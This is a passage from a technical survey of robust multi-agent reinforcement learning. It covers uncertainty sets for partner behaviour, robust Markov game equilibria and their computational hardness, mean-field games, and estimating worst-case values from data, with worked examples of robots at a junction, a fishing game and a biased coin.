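If each joint action has its own uncertainty set, the adversary wastes any allowance for joint actions whose outcomes are already as bad as possible. It can use its whole allowance where it does damage if there is instead a single set around the average, called the fictitious set. At equal radius, the fictitious set therefore never gives a higher value. Wang notes that the two constructions agree for contamination sets, in which an arbitrary distribution replaces the nominal one with a fixed probability, because the worst case is then linear in the nominal row.

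Wang's example has the same structure as the room with two doors if B's nominal policy is to hide the reward behind each door with equal probability. The table compares both kinds of ball with a set in which only B's policy can change and B acts at the same time as A. In the room, A flips a coin and the radius is 0.5. At the junction, A goes and the radius is 0.03.

| What the set contains | Chance of success in the room | Value of "go" at the junction |
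|---|---|---|
| Changes in B's policy, with exact physics | 0.50 | 5.20 |
| Ball around each joint action, with B's policy fixed | 0.25 | 5.29 |
| Ball around the average (fictitious set) | 0 | 5.20 |

At the junction, the ball around each joint action gives a floor of 5.29, which is slightly too high if B's policy changes. The ball allows the probability of a collision to rise only to 0.0785, because the 5% of cases in which B already fails to yield can't get worse. If B fails to yield 8% of the time, the true value falls to 5.2. The fictitious set covers this change. More generally, if B's policy moves by at most ε and each physical row by at most δ, the induced kernel moves by at most ε + δ, so a fictitious set of that radius contains the new kernel.

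A fictitious set has a separate ball for each of A's actions, so its worst case can depend on A's action, which a partner acting simultaneously couldn't have seen. In the room example, the value therefore drops to 0, although no choice by B could push it below 0.5.

Shi and colleagues defend their uncertainty sets with experiments from behavioural economics. In these experiments, people facing unpredictable players tend to average over what the others might do and then allow for risk, rather than allowing for risk in each case and then averaging. Shi and colleagues also argue that, with the other policies fixed, each agent faces a standard single-agent robust problem against an "overall environment" that can alter both the physics and the other players' behaviour. The second argument is more relevant to safety, because an evaluator can't determine which set contains the true dynamics from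 how people weigh risk.

A fictitious set is centred on the partners' current policies, so it changes when they retrain, and a worst-case guarantee computed earlier may no longer hold. Later work still uses such sets, partly because learning equilibria with them takes fewer samples. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (2026) extends them to large state spaces by assuming a simple linear form for the nominal kernel, while leaving the other kernels in the set unrestricted.

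### Partners that remember and learn

*Robust Stochastic Bayesian Games for Behavior Space Coverage* (Bernhard and Knoll, 2020) models other drivers as remembering past events and having intentions that nobody else can observe. The induced kernel includes neither, because in it B reacts only to the current state.

The floor still holds when B has memory if the uncertainty set is rectangular and A's policy depends only on the current state, because the floor then also covers dynamics that change from step to step. So if B's probability of failing to yield stays between 2% and 8% at every crossing, A's floor of 5.2 per crossing holds no matter how or why that probability changes within the range.

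Learning is a problem when it takes B out of the range, for example if B stops yielding because A's new policy detours more often. The statistical guarantee in the previous section assumed that the true kernel doesn't depend on which policy the developers choose, but it does when B learns. The set then has to contain B's eventual response to the new policy, and the old data may contain little evidence about that response.

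Even when the set is wide enough, a rectangular worst case ignores that people are fairly consistent. A driver who has yielded at three junctions will probably yield at the fourth. Bernhard and Knoll use this consistency by dividing the range of possible behaviour into types. Their planner assumes the worst within each type, then averages over the types, weighted by how well each one fits what the other driver has done so far.

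A similar calculation is possible at the junction. Suppose a considerate B fails to yield at most 10% of the time, an aggressive B fails to yield between 10% and 50% of the time, and A is 90% sure that B is considerate. The worst value of "go" is 4 if B is considerate and −20 if B is aggressive, so the weighted average is 1.6, compared with −20 for the worst case over the whole range. In simulated intersection crossings and lane changes, Bernhard and Knoll's planner succeeded more often than a version without the worst-case step, and as often as one that knew the other drivers' true behaviour. But the weighted average is a lower bound on the expected value only if the weights are right, and they may be wrong because an aggressive driver can look considerate for a while.

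Intentions are hard to measure, so Bernhard and Knoll define behaviour by physical quantities, such as the gap a driver wants to leave when crossing in front of another car. An expert can set limits on this gap without knowing why drivers choose it. These limits can also cover rare manoeuvres, such as emergency braking, that recorded data often miss.

### Partners that collude

With several partners, an agent's value can depend on how their actions are correlated as well as on how each one behaves. Suppose robot B can block one of two lanes and robot C can block the other. Robot A earns 10 if at least one lane is free and loses 50 if both are blocked. B and C each block their lane 10% of the time. If they act independently, both lanes are blocked 1% of the time and A's value is 9.4. If they always block together, A's value is 4. Each robot's own policy is the same in both cases, so logs that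 recorded them separately would look the same, but the two joint policies differ by a TV distance of 0.18.

The evaluator can cover collusion by treating all the partners as one player who chooses all their actions. However, the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of partners, and ten partners with two actions each already have 1,024. Bernhard and Knoll save computation by finding each driver's most harmful action separately, and argue that in short interactions the combination is close to the worst joint action. This approach can fail in the two-lane example, where neither B nor C gains anything by blocking its lane while the other leaves its lane open. A search that considers one robot at a time may therefore never find the case in which both block.

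### Hidden information and direct rewards

Suppose B always yields except on emergency trips, which make up 5% of its trips and which A can't tell apart from the rest. A can wait safely at the junction and needs B to yield only once in ten attempts during the same trip. An induced kernel with a 5% failure rate puts the chance of ten refusals in a row at about one in ten trillion, and a radius of 0.03 raises it only to about one in 90 billion. The true chance is one in twenty. A larger sample wouldn't help, because 5% is the correct average. The evaluator has to add the type of trip to the state or widen the set until it includes a B that never yields.

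The partner may also affect A's reward without affecting the next state. A set of partner policies then gives a set of paired rewards and kernels. Suppose one action of B gives A a reward of 10 now and leads to a state worth 0, while the other gives no reward now and leads to a state with a discounted value of 10. A gets 10 either way, but an evaluator who took the worst reward and the worst next state separately would report 0.

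Recording B's action as part of the next state solves this. The reward again depends only on A's state, A's action and the next state, as the robust Bellman operator requires. The distance bound also becomes exact, because different actions of B now always lead to different next states. But this can multiply the number of states by the number of B's actions.

### Partners about whom nothing is known

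If the evaluator does not rule out any partner policy, the set contains everything B could do. The highest return A can then guarantee, whatever the others do, is its *security value*. At the junction this is 4, from taking the detour, since "go" guarantees only −50. If A's only alternative to going were to wait for a reward of 0, its security value would be 0 and it would never cross.

The order of moves still matters at this extreme, as in the room with two doors. Bernhard and Knoll describe a common planning rule in which A picks the action whose worst-case outcome is best. This rule assumes the partner can see A's action before responding, so it may understate what A could guarantee by randomising. Some methods that train agents to cope with faulty teammates use the same rule.

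The security value is the right benchmark against an opponent that gains what A loses, because such an opponent has a reason to choose the actions that are worst for A. Most partners have no such reason. When two robots must lift a table together, neither can guarantee anything if the other may take any action. Any stronger guarantee depends on an assumption about the partner, for example that it follows the traffic rules or has a known failure rate, and an assessor can check that assumption separately.

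### Corrupted observations

Treating other agents as part of the dynamics doesn't account for an agent that misperceives the state. Han, Su and colleagues (2022), in *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?*, study games in which an adversary replaces the state each agent sees with another from a permitted set, such as all readings within a sensor's margin of error. The true state still evolves according to the correct transition kernel, but the agents choose their actions based on false states, which may differ between agents.

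Suppose A has a camera that shows whether B is slowing down, and B yields exactly when it slows, which is 95% of the time. A goes if it sees B slowing and detours otherwise. With a working camera, this policy is worth 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 4 = 9.7. If an adversary can reverse the image, A detours when the way is clear and drives into B when it isn't, and the value drops to 0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 50 = 1.3. The model of B is still exactly right, so a robust evaluation of the dynamics with radius 0 would give 9.7. A policy that always detours keeps its value of 4 because it ignores the camera.

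The damage thus depends on how the policy uses its observations, so no single set of kernels can represent it for all policies. Evaluating one fixed policy remains manageable, because Han and colleagues show that finding the worst corruption is an ordinary decision problem for the adversary, as it is for rectangular dynamics.

Finding a good policy is harder with corrupted observations than with rectangular uncertainty about the dynamics. Han and colleagues prove that there may be no policy that is best from every starting state, since agents that can't tell two states apart may have to do worse from one to do better from the other. The corresponding Nash equilibrium may not exist either. They therefore have the agents maximise the worst-case value averaged over starting states, and prove that some policy achieves this maximum when there are finitely many states and actions.

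## When every agent plans for its own worst case

So far one agent has planned for the worst while its partners followed given policies. If the partners are cautious too, each agent responds to policies that the others chose with different worst cases in mind. A *robust Markov game* models this. Each agent i has its own uncertainty set 𝒫ᵢ and scores a joint policy by its own robust value:

Wᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = min over P in 𝒫ᵢ of Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ, P)

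Agents can have different radii, so a cautious robot may share a junction with a less cautious one. The uncertainty sets can also include rewards. Zhang, Sun and colleagues studied this model in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (2020) because autonomous racing policies trained in simulation often do worse on a real track. They call the adversary "nature". It plays against each agent separately, so Shi and colleagues count 2n players in a game with n agents.

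The robust equilibria are the equilibria from the first section with Wᵢ in place of Vᵢ. In a *robust Nash equilibrium*, no agent can raise its own robust value by deviating alone:

Wᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ Wᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) for every agent i and every alternative π′ᵢ

A *robust coarse correlated equilibrium* meets the same condition with a joint policy σ that may coordinate the actions.

As before, Wᵢ is a lower bound on agent i's return if the true kernel is in 𝒫ᵢ. The bound holds only while the other agents keep their policies fixed, unless 𝒫ᵢ is wide enough to cover changes in those policies, as a fictitious set can be.

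### When a robust equilibrium exists

Kardeş, Ordóñez and Hall proved in 2011 that discounted robust games have robust Nash equilibria in policies that depend only on the current state. Zhang and colleagues give a version for finitely many states and actions, where the possible rewards and transitions in each state form a bounded set that includes its boundary. The argument runs roughly as follows:

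1. Hold the other agents' policies fixed. Agent i then faces a single-agent robust problem, and because the robust Bellman operator is a contraction, this problem has exactly one best value for each state.
2. In each state, the agent's worst-case payoff is the lowest of many functions that are linear in its action probabilities. Such a minimum is concave, so any mixture of two best responses is also a best response.
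3. If the other agents' policies change gradually towards some limit, and agent i's best responses approach a limit too, the second limit is a best response to the first.
4. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem says that under these conditions some joint policy is a best response to itself, which makes it a robust Nash equilibrium.

Every robust Nash equilibrium is also a robust coarse correlated equilibrium, so those exist as well.

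### The fishing example

The first section mentioned a game by Shi and colleagues whose equilibrium flips when one parameter moves from 0.051 to 0.049. The game can be solved by hand. In each round, a fisherman fishes legally or illegally, and an officer patrols or stays in. Illegal fishing brings a punishment with probability p, whether or not the officer patrols. The game's state is the number of punishments so far, and the fisherman loses the licence when it reaches 100. The expected rewards per round are:

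| | Officer stays in | Officer patrols |
|---|---|---|
| Legal fishing | Fisherman −1, officer 1 | Fisherman −1, officer 0 |
| Illegal fishing | Fisherman −20p, officer 1 | Fisherman −20p, officer 3 − 2p |

The officer does better by patrolling if the fishing is illegal and by staying in if it is legal. The fisherman's reward doesn't depend on the officer, and illegal fishing gives the higher reward when p is below 0.05. In city A, where p = 0.049, illegal fishing is worth −0.98 per round, so the fisherman fishes illegally, the officer patrols, and the licence lasts about 2,040 rounds on average. In city B, where p = 0.051, it is worth −1.02, so the fisherman fishes legally and the officer stays in.

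Now suppose both players allow for an error of 0.005 in p. The fisherman's worst case for illegal fishing is −20 × 0.054 = −1.08 in city A and −20 × 0.056 = −1.12 in city B. Both are below −1, so legal fishing without patrols is the only robust equilibrium in both cities.

This stability is limited because planning for the worst case moves the threshold but doesn't remove it. A fisherman who allows for an error of 0.005 switches at a nominal p of 0.045 instead of 0.05. Two cities with p = 0.044 and p = 0.046 would therefore have the same ordinary equilibrium but opposite robust ones.

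Losing the licence doesn't lower the fisherman's expected reward in this model, because expected rewards are the same after the 100th punishment as before it. In city A, both players get less at the robust equilibrium than at the ordinary one, with the fisherman getting −1 instead of −0.98 and the officer 1 instead of 2.90. One may still prefer the robust outcome because the fishing is legal, but neither reward function includes that preference. The example proves that an exact equilibrium can flip after a tiny change and that a margin can prevent a particular flip. We can't infer from one constructed game how often real systems are near such a threshold, or whether caution usually leads to the better side of it.

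A robust equilibrium is also not always an equilibrium of the real game. For example, a fisherman in city A who learned that p is exactly 0.049 would gain 0.02 per round by switching to illegal fishing.

Neyman (2026), in *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, defines robustness differently, looking for one joint strategy that is an approximate equilibrium in every game close to the nominal one and whose payoffs hardly change across those games. Legal fishing without patrols qualifies for every p from 0.049 to 0.051, since no player can gain more than 0.02 per round by deviating. Illegal fishing with patrols also qualifies. The abrupt flip in the fishing game therefore results from requiring exact equilibria.

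Neyman's theorems concern errors in how players weigh present against future payoffs. If these errors are small enough, every two-player game with finitely many states and actions has such a strategy, although it may have to depend on past play even where the current state would normally be enough. Neyman leaves errors in the transition probabilities as an open problem.

### Worst cases that cannot happen together

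Suppose a coin lands heads with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. Agent A receives 1 on heads and agent B receives 1 on tails. A's worst case is a 0.4 probability of heads and B's is a 0.6 probability, so each has a robust value of 0.4. But their payoffs add up to 1 on every toss, so no probability in this range gives both agents an expected payoff of 0.4.

The robust values add up to 0.8, a correct but loose lower bound on the total. In general, the sum of the agents' robust values can't exceed the robust value of their summed reward, because the second calculation must use the same kernel for all the agents.

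This can make agents reject plans that are better for them jointly. Suppose A and B toss the coin only if both agree, and otherwise receive 0.45 each. The coin's robust value to each agent is 0.4, so each prefers the 0.45. In every robust Nash equilibrium, at least one of them refuses and they receive 0.9 in total, although the coin would have given them a total of 1 however it landed. If the coin is fair in the nominal model, agreeing is an ordinary Nash equilibrium worth 0.5 to each.

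If A and B can split the winnings equally, refusing is a mistake, because each would get 0.5 however the coin lands, which is more than 0.45. If they can't, B's caution may be justified, since B expects less than 0.45 from the coin if the probability of heads is above 0.55. But A's and B's fears can't both come true, because the coin can't be biased toward both heads and tails.

Individual floors can also miss harm to the group. If A and B are robots and the coin decides which one gets power, each robot's worst-case chance of going without is 60%, yet one of them always goes without. A robust equilibrium protects each member against its own worst case, but it gives no guarantee about joint events like this or about bystanders, who have no robust value in the game. An assessor who cares about the total reward, or about the chance that any robot fails, should treat the joint policy as a single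 policy and compute the worst case of that quantity directly.

If all agents have the same reward and the same uncertainty set, they share a worst case, and this conflict disappears. They may still settle on a poor equilibrium because no agent can improve it alone.

### Why zero-sum games become hard

Now let A win 1 from B on heads and lose 1 to B on tails. This game is *zero-sum*, meaning one player's gain is always the other's loss. Each player's expected payoff lies between −0.2 and 0.2, depending on the coin. Both therefore have a robust value of −0.2, so their robust values don't sum to zero. *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward* points out that this removes the main tool for solving zero-sum games, which is that the most one player can guarantee itself equals the lowest payoff the other can hold it to. These two numbers can differ when each player has its own worst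 kernel.

McMahan, Artiglio and Xie (2024), in *Roping in Uncertainty*, proved that finding a robust Nash equilibrium is *PPAD-hard* even for two players in a one-step zero-sum game with uncertain rewards. A fast method for a PPAD-hard problem would give a fast method for every problem in PPAD, a class of problems in which a solution always exists but may be hard to find. The standard example is a huge network of one-way links in which each point has at most one link in and at most one link out. Given a point with a link out and none in, the task is to find another point where a path starts or ends. The path from the given point must end somewhere, because looping back would give some point two incoming links. But it may have exponentially many steps, and nobody knows a general shortcut.

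Finding a Nash equilibrium of an arbitrary two-player game is already known to be PPAD-hard, whereas a standard technique called linear programming solves ordinary zero-sum games quickly. McMahan and colleagues' proof hides an arbitrary game inside the uncertainty of a zero-sum one. The game of chicken from the first section shows how this can work:

1. Subtract 7 from every payoff, which leaves the equilibria unchanged. The drivers now get −1 each if both swerve and −7 each if both go straight. If only one swerves, that driver gets −5 and the other gets 0.
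2. Take a second game in which every nominal payoff is 0. It is zero-sum.
3. Let each driver's uncertain payoff for each outcome range from the number in step 1 up to 0.
4. Each driver's worst case is now the number in step 1, whatever policies they choose. The robust equilibria of the second game are therefore the equilibria of chicken.

The same works for any two-player game, so a fast method for solving robust zero-sum games would also solve every two-player game quickly. The proof needs only sa-rectangular uncertainty, the most restrictive kind. McMahan and colleagues also show that the problem is PPAD-hard even with two states and two steps, when the rewards are known and only the transitions are uncertain.

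Coarse correlated equilibria are easier to compute. In a game with a fixed number of steps, Shi and colleagues work backwards from the last step and solve a linear program in each state, which takes polynomial time once the nominal model is known. This method doesn't work for the discounted games in the first section, because they have no last step and a policy that depends only on the state can't vary over time. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang's hardness result for ordinary discounted games with such policies also applies to robust ones, because an ordinary game is a robust game with radius 0.

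### Robustness as a penalty

The worst case over uncertain rewards can be written as a penalty. In a one-step game, let r be agent i's nominal reward table and let the true table be r + e, where the error e comes from a set ℰ. Then

Wᵢ = (expected nominal reward) − max over e in ℰ of (expected loss from e)

The second term depends only on the agents' policies, because maximising over the unknown error removes it from the term. A game in which agents maximise their reward minus such a term is called a *regularised game*. McMahan and colleagues prove that a joint policy is a robust Nash equilibrium exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium of the matching regularised game. For games with several steps, they apply the same argument to each step, working backwards from the last.

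Suppose an agent has two actions with nominal rewards 5 and 4.8, its partner's action is fixed, and the squared errors in the two rewards add up to at most 1. In the worst case, these errors reduce the agent's expected reward by the square root of the sum of its squared action probabilities. Always choosing the better action therefore gives a worst-case expected reward of 5 − 1 = 4, while choosing each action half the time gives 4.9 − 0.71 = 4.19. Mixing helps because the adversary can no longer do as much damage by concentrating the whole error on one action.

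If the transitions are uncertain, the penalty also depends on the values of the next states. The section on fixed policies has a single-agent example, in which the penalty is γρ times the gap between the highest and lowest values.

The equivalence also identifies some games that are easy to solve. Suppose that in a regularised zero-sum game, each player's penalty splits into one part that depends on its own policy and another that depends on its opponent's. A player can't change the second part, so it doesn't affect the player's choice. Removing it leaves a zero-sum game in which each player's penalty depends only on its own policy. McMahan and colleagues show that such a game can be solved in polynomial time if the penalties are suitably curved and easy to compute. In the chicken construction, the penalty depends on the combination of both drivers' actions, so it doesn't split.

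Developers already use regularisation to stabilise training, and the equivalence means that some of their policies are unintentionally robust. But the form of the penalty determines the uncertainty set, which may not resemble the errors in a real simulator.

The most common regulariser is an entropy bonus, which rewards an agent for acting randomly. McMahan and colleagues match it to an uncertainty set that changes with the agent's own policy. Such a set is hard to interpret as a description of the world, since the true rewards don't change when an agent adjusts its action probabilities. The bonus is also never negative, so the regularised value is at least as high as the nominal return and can't be used as a lower bound on the return.

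### Long-run averages

For a system that runs indefinitely, such as a warehouse, average reward per step may be a better measure than discounted return. *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward* shows that a robust Nash equilibrium may not exist under this measure, at least among policies that don't change over time. The counterexample is a zero-sum game with only three states.

Long-run average rewards are difficult to handle because a small change in policy can make them jump. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step until it enters a broken state, where it earns 0 forever. Its average is 1 if it never takes the action that can break it, but 0 if it takes that action with even a tiny probability at every step, because it will eventually break. A discounted return would change only slightly. The existence proof for discounted games relies on best responses that don't jump in this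 way. It also relies on a Bellman equation having a single solution, which may not be true in average-reward problems.

An equilibrium exists if the game is *irreducible* and the uncertainty set is convex and includes its boundary. In an irreducible game, the agents can get from every state to every other under any deterministic joint policy and any kernel in the uncertainty set. An irreducible game therefore cannot include permanent breakdowns, which safety assessors often worry about. A second theorem covers *weakly communicating* games, which can have several groups of states that the process may never leave, as long as the best robust average is still well defined.

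Two algorithms search for these equilibria. The first repeatedly solves a one-step game in every state. Solving these games is PPAD-hard in general, and the algorithm needs further assumptions to converge. The second avoids solving them by gradually reducing a measure of how far the current policies are from equilibrium, but it is only guaranteed to approach a point where small adjustments bring no further improvement. One can also solve discounted games with γ close to 1, since their robust equilibria approximate those of the average-reward game.

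### Very large populations

With hundreds of agents, even writing down the joint actions is impractical. A *mean-field game* avoids this by assuming that the agents are interchangeable and that each reacts only to the share of the population in each state. Wang (2026), in *Stationary Robust Mean-Field Games Under Model Mismatches*, adds an uncertainty set to this model. A robust mean-field equilibrium consists of a population distribution μ, a policy π and a kernel p such that:

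- π has the highest robust value for an agent facing the population μ;
- p is a worst kernel for an agent that follows π;
- μ stays the same if everyone follows π and the dynamics are p.

Wang proves that such an equilibrium exists if there are finitely many states and actions, the uncertainty sets are convex and include their boundaries, and the sets and rewards change continuously with the population. The conflict in the coin example can't arise here, because all agents have the same reward function and the same kernel is worst for all of them.

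When the number of agents is finite, an agent can gain by abandoning the mean-field policy. An adversary targeting one agent can also choose the dynamics of all the others, and may send them wherever they get in that agent's way, even if this doesn't hurt the others. In an ordinary mean-field game, random differences between agents average out as the population grows, but an adversary can push everyone in the same direction. Wang constructs games in which the gain from abandoning the mean-field policy is at least (γκ − 1)/(1 − γ) however many agents there are, where κ is a parameter of the construction that can be any number above 1/γ. With γ = 0.9 and κ = 2, the gain is 8.

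The mean-field policy becomes an approximate equilibrium in large populations under the extra assumption that what a deviating agent experiences at each step approaches the mean-field model's prediction as the population grows. If the mismatch at each step shrinks like 1/√N for N agents and grows at most linearly over time, an agent can gain at most a constant divided by (1−γ)²√N by deviating. Halving this bound takes four times as many agents. If the constant stays the same, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the bound 100 times larger, and offsetting that increase takes 10,000 times as many agents.

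Wang's algorithm alternates between finding a robust best response to the current population and updating the population. The computation it needs doesn't depend on the number of agents. It converges if the dynamics mix quickly and respond only weakly to changes in the population. In a small simulation, agents on a ring of states could stay or move clockwise towards a goal, and they earned less in crowded states. The robust policy's worst-case value fell less than the ordinary mean-field policy's as the uncertainty radius grew, and the gain from deviating shrank at about the predicted rate. The uncertainty sets in this simulation didn't depend on the population, so crowding affected the agents' rewards but not the errors in their dynamics.

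## Estimating the worst case from data

In the calculations so far, the nominal kernel was known. In practice an evaluator has to estimate it from observed transitions, all of which come from the nominal environment. The robust value is a return in some other environment that nobody has sampled. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025) point out in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* that the transitions that matter most in the worst case may be rare in the data or missing from it.

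Estimation is still often possible because the usual uncertainty set is a ball around the nominal kernel. Given the radius and the values of the next states, the worst case depends only on the nominal next-state distribution, which can be estimated from samples. More data reduces the error in that estimate but not the difference between the nominal environment and the real one, which the radius has to cover.

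### A floor from 100 crossings

Suppose engineers don't know the probability q that B fails to yield, and they watch A cross the junction 100 times without a collision. If q were 5%, as in the nominal model used so far, a run like this would have a probability of only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The 95% upper confidence limit is the value of q at which the run has a probability of exactly 5%:

(1 − q)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 2.95%

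"Go" is worth 10 − 60q, so with 95% confidence it is worth at least 10 − 60 × 0.0295, or about 8.2. This lower bound first exceeds the detour's value of 4 after 29 crossings without a collision, and it reaches 9.4 after 299.

With five collisions in 100 crossings, the observed rate is 5% and the best estimate for "go" is 7, as in the nominal model. But the upper limit on q is about 10.2%, so the floor is 3.9, just below the detour's value.

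These limits assume that the crossings are independent. If B behaves the same way throughout a trip, as on the emergency trips in an earlier example, 100 crossings on ten trips amount to ten observations. The upper limit is then 26% and the floor is −5.5.

The floor of 8.2 also applies only to B as it behaved during the test. If B's failure rate might later rise by 3 percentage points, the limit increases from 2.95% to 5.95% and the floor drops to 6.4. Further crossings could reduce the 2.95% but not the added 3 points.

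### Why plug-in estimates are too high

The *plug-in* method, the simplest way to estimate a robust value, replaces each nominal row with the observed frequencies and computes the worst case as if they were exact. For an ordinary backup this is right on average, because the expected value of the next state is linear in the row. The robust backup isn't linear, so the same argument doesn't apply to it.

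Suppose an action leads to a state worth 1 with probability p and otherwise to a state worth 0. An adversary with TV radius ρ can lower the probability of success to p − ρ, but not below 0, so the robust value is max(p − ρ, 0). When p is close to ρ, sampling noise can raise the estimate of this value more than it can lower it, because the estimate can't fall below 0.

Wang, whose paper on joint actions supplied an earlier example, uses the case p = ρ = 1/2 to show how slowly this bias can shrink. The true robust value is 0. With one sample, the plug-in estimate is 0 or 1/2 with equal probability, so it averages 1/4. The average falls to 1/8 with two samples, 0.09 with four and 0.02 with 100.

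For TV sets, Wang proves that the bias is never negative and never exceeds the gap between the highest and lowest next-state values, divided by 4√n for n samples. The gap at the junction is 60, so with 100 samples the bias is at most 1.5. The actual bias there is negligible, because the bend in the formula is at a collision rate of 97% when ρ = 0.03. The bias matters more where much of the value comes from an outcome whose probability is close to the radius.

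### Worst cases from nominal averages

One can also write the TV backup as a search over a single number α:

robust average = m + max over α of [ average of min(v − m, α) − ρα ]

Here v is the worth of the next state, m is the lowest worth of any state, and α ranges from 0 to the difference between the highest and lowest worth. The formula caps the worth of each outcome at α above the minimum, averages over the nominal row and subtracts ρα. For "go" with ρ = 0.03, v − m is 60 with probability 0.95 and 0 otherwise. The bracket is then 0.95α − 0.03α, which reaches its maximum of 55.2 at α = 60. Adding m = −50 gives 5.2, as before.

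This is the *dual form*. It uses only the nominal distribution, so we can estimate the average from nominal samples. Wang notes that we need to check α only at 0 and at the values in the batch, so we can find the maximum by sorting the samples.

An evaluator can also use the dual form to remove the upward bias, which arises because the plug-in method uses the same samples to choose α and to compute the average. Since the formula is a maximum, any fixed α gives a lower bound on the robust average. Choosing α with one batch of samples and averaging over a fresh batch therefore gives an estimate that is, on average, no higher than the true value. In Wang's example, this estimate would average exactly 0.

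For Kullback–Leibler (KL) sets of radius δ, Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, use the corresponding formula:

robust average = max over λ of [ −λ log(average of e^(−v/λ)) − λδ ]

The exponential gives low-valued outcomes most of the weight, so the estimate depends heavily on how often the worst outcomes happen to appear in the sample. Using a fresh batch doesn't fully remove the bias here, because minus the logarithm of a sample average is still too high on average.

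### Outcomes missing from the data

Suppose B always yields in the simulator, so the data contain no collisions. A TV set still allows collisions, but a KL set rules them out at any radius. So does a set based on the chi-square (χ²) divergence, which sums (p − p̂)²/p̂ over the outcomes. The table shows the highest collision rate in each kind of set, with radii chosen so that the three agree when the nominal rate is 5%.

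| Nominal collision rate | TV, radius 0.03 | KL, radius 0.0081 | χ², radius 0.0189 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| 1% | 4% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| 0.1% | 3.1% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| 0 | 3% | 0 | 0 |

If the simulator has no collisions, the robust value of "go" is 8.2 with the TV set and 10 with the KL and χ² sets, which therefore give no protection against a hazard missing from the simulator. A hazard that is in the simulator can also be missing from the data by chance. A collision with a probability of 1% is absent from 37% of datasets of 100 crossings, and a KL set centred on such a dataset excludes collisions.

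A total variation (TV) set includes the collision, but the data contain nothing about what follows it. In the junction example, the loss of 50 is given. In a longer task, the loss might depend on whether A can still brake and whether other robots stop in time. The quantity m in the dual form is the lowest value of any state, including states that never appear in the data, so the evaluator has to get m from another source or assume the lowest possible return.

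Some published guarantees for total variation (TV) uncertainty sets don't cover unseen outcomes either. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) note in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* that earlier papers defined TV in a way that excludes every outcome with nominal probability 0. They prove that the dual form holds without this restriction. Anyone relying on a TV guarantee should check which definition it uses.

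### Simulators and fixed datasets

The most convenient source of data is a simulator that the evaluator can start in any state with any joint action. If the simulator models what happens after a collision, the evaluator can sample with A in that state, even if normal driving never leads to it. Shi and colleagues assume this kind of access. Their method draws the same number of samples for every step, state and joint action, estimates the nominal kernel from the sample frequencies, and computes the robust backups with the dual form.

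An evaluator with a fixed dataset can't collect more samples where they are needed. *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Blanchet, Lu and colleagues, 2023) shows that, to find a good robust policy, the data need to cover only the states and actions that the best robust policy would encounter, both in the nominal environment and under the perturbed kernels. For evaluating one finished policy, data that cover what that policy would encounter are enough.

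Their algorithm considers all nominal models that fit the data reasonably well, draws an uncertainty set around each, and scores a policy by its lowest return across all the sets. The junction floor of 6.4 is a small example, since it allows first for sampling error and then for a change in B's behaviour. The remaining error shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of recorded trajectories, so halving it takes four times as much data.

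Games need broader data, because an equilibrium requires that no agent can gain by changing its policy alone. Blanchet and colleagues require the dataset to cover what would happen if any one agent switched to another policy while the rest kept to the equilibrium, again under the perturbed kernels. A log of drivers who all obey the traffic lights isn't enough, because it doesn't show what happens to a driver who ignores them.

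### What live interaction cannot reveal

A learner that interacts with the nominal environment sees only the states its actions reach in that environment. Lu and colleagues prove that this can make robust learning impossible, however long the learner continues. In their example, an agent takes three steps, earning 1 in a good state and 0 in a bad one. It starts in the good state and, in the nominal environment, always stays there. In the bad state, one of two actions returns it to the good state with probability p, and the other with a lower probability q. The learner isn't told which action is better.

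Let p = 0.9, q = 0.5 and the TV radius be 0.1. In the worst case, the agent falls into the bad state with probability 0.1. The best policy then has a robust value of 2.79, while a policy that picks the wrong action there has 2.75. Since the agent never visits the bad state in training, no amount of data helps it choose, and choosing at random loses an average of 0.02 per episode.

Lu and colleagues measure the learner's *regret*, the total amount by which its policies fall short of the best robust value. They show that any algorithm's regret over K episodes of H steps can grow in proportion to ρHK. A very small chance of reaching the bad state in the nominal environment doesn't help much. If that chance is 2⁻³⁰ per episode, the learner would need about a billion episodes to see the state once.

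The example is also a problem for evaluation, because a fixed policy's robust value is either 2.79 or 2.75, depending on a fact that an evaluator can't learn from the data. The evaluator can still report a valid lower bound of 2.71 by assuming that the agent earns nothing after a fall.

Lu and colleagues remove the impossibility by assuming that the lowest robust value of any state is 0. This holds, for instance, if the environment has a failure state that the agent can't leave and that gives no reward. An adversary then moves as much probability as it can to a state whose value is known to be 0, so the worst case equals 1 − ρ times the worst case over kernels that multiply no nominal probability by more than 1/(1 − ρ). These kernels allow only transitions that the learner can observe. Their algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best robust value in about min(H, 1/ρ) × H²SA/ε² episodes,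 where S and A are the numbers of states and actions.

Zheng and Lin (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation*, extend both the impossibility and the remedy to games. They argue that one can always add an isolated failure state, because this doesn't change the nominal game. But it can change the robust values. In the three-step example, it lowers the best robust value from 2.79 to 2.71, because the adversary now prefers total failure to the bad state. The assumption is harmless where total failure is a real possibility, but elsewhere it makes learning possible by replacing the original worst case with a more severe one.

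Having several agents further increases the amount of data needed. In *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction*, Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) prove that even when the data can reveal every relevant transition, regret can grow like the square root of the product of the number of episodes and the number of joint actions. The number of episodes needed to reach a given average regret can therefore grow in proportion to the number of joint actions. Wang points out that this bound concerns Nash equilibria, which are expected to require this much data even in ordinary games.

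*Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* avoids the problem of missing data by letting agents interact with perturbed environments in the uncertainty set. Engineers can do this in a simulator with adjustable friction or delays, but not on a public road.

### How the cost grows with the number of agents

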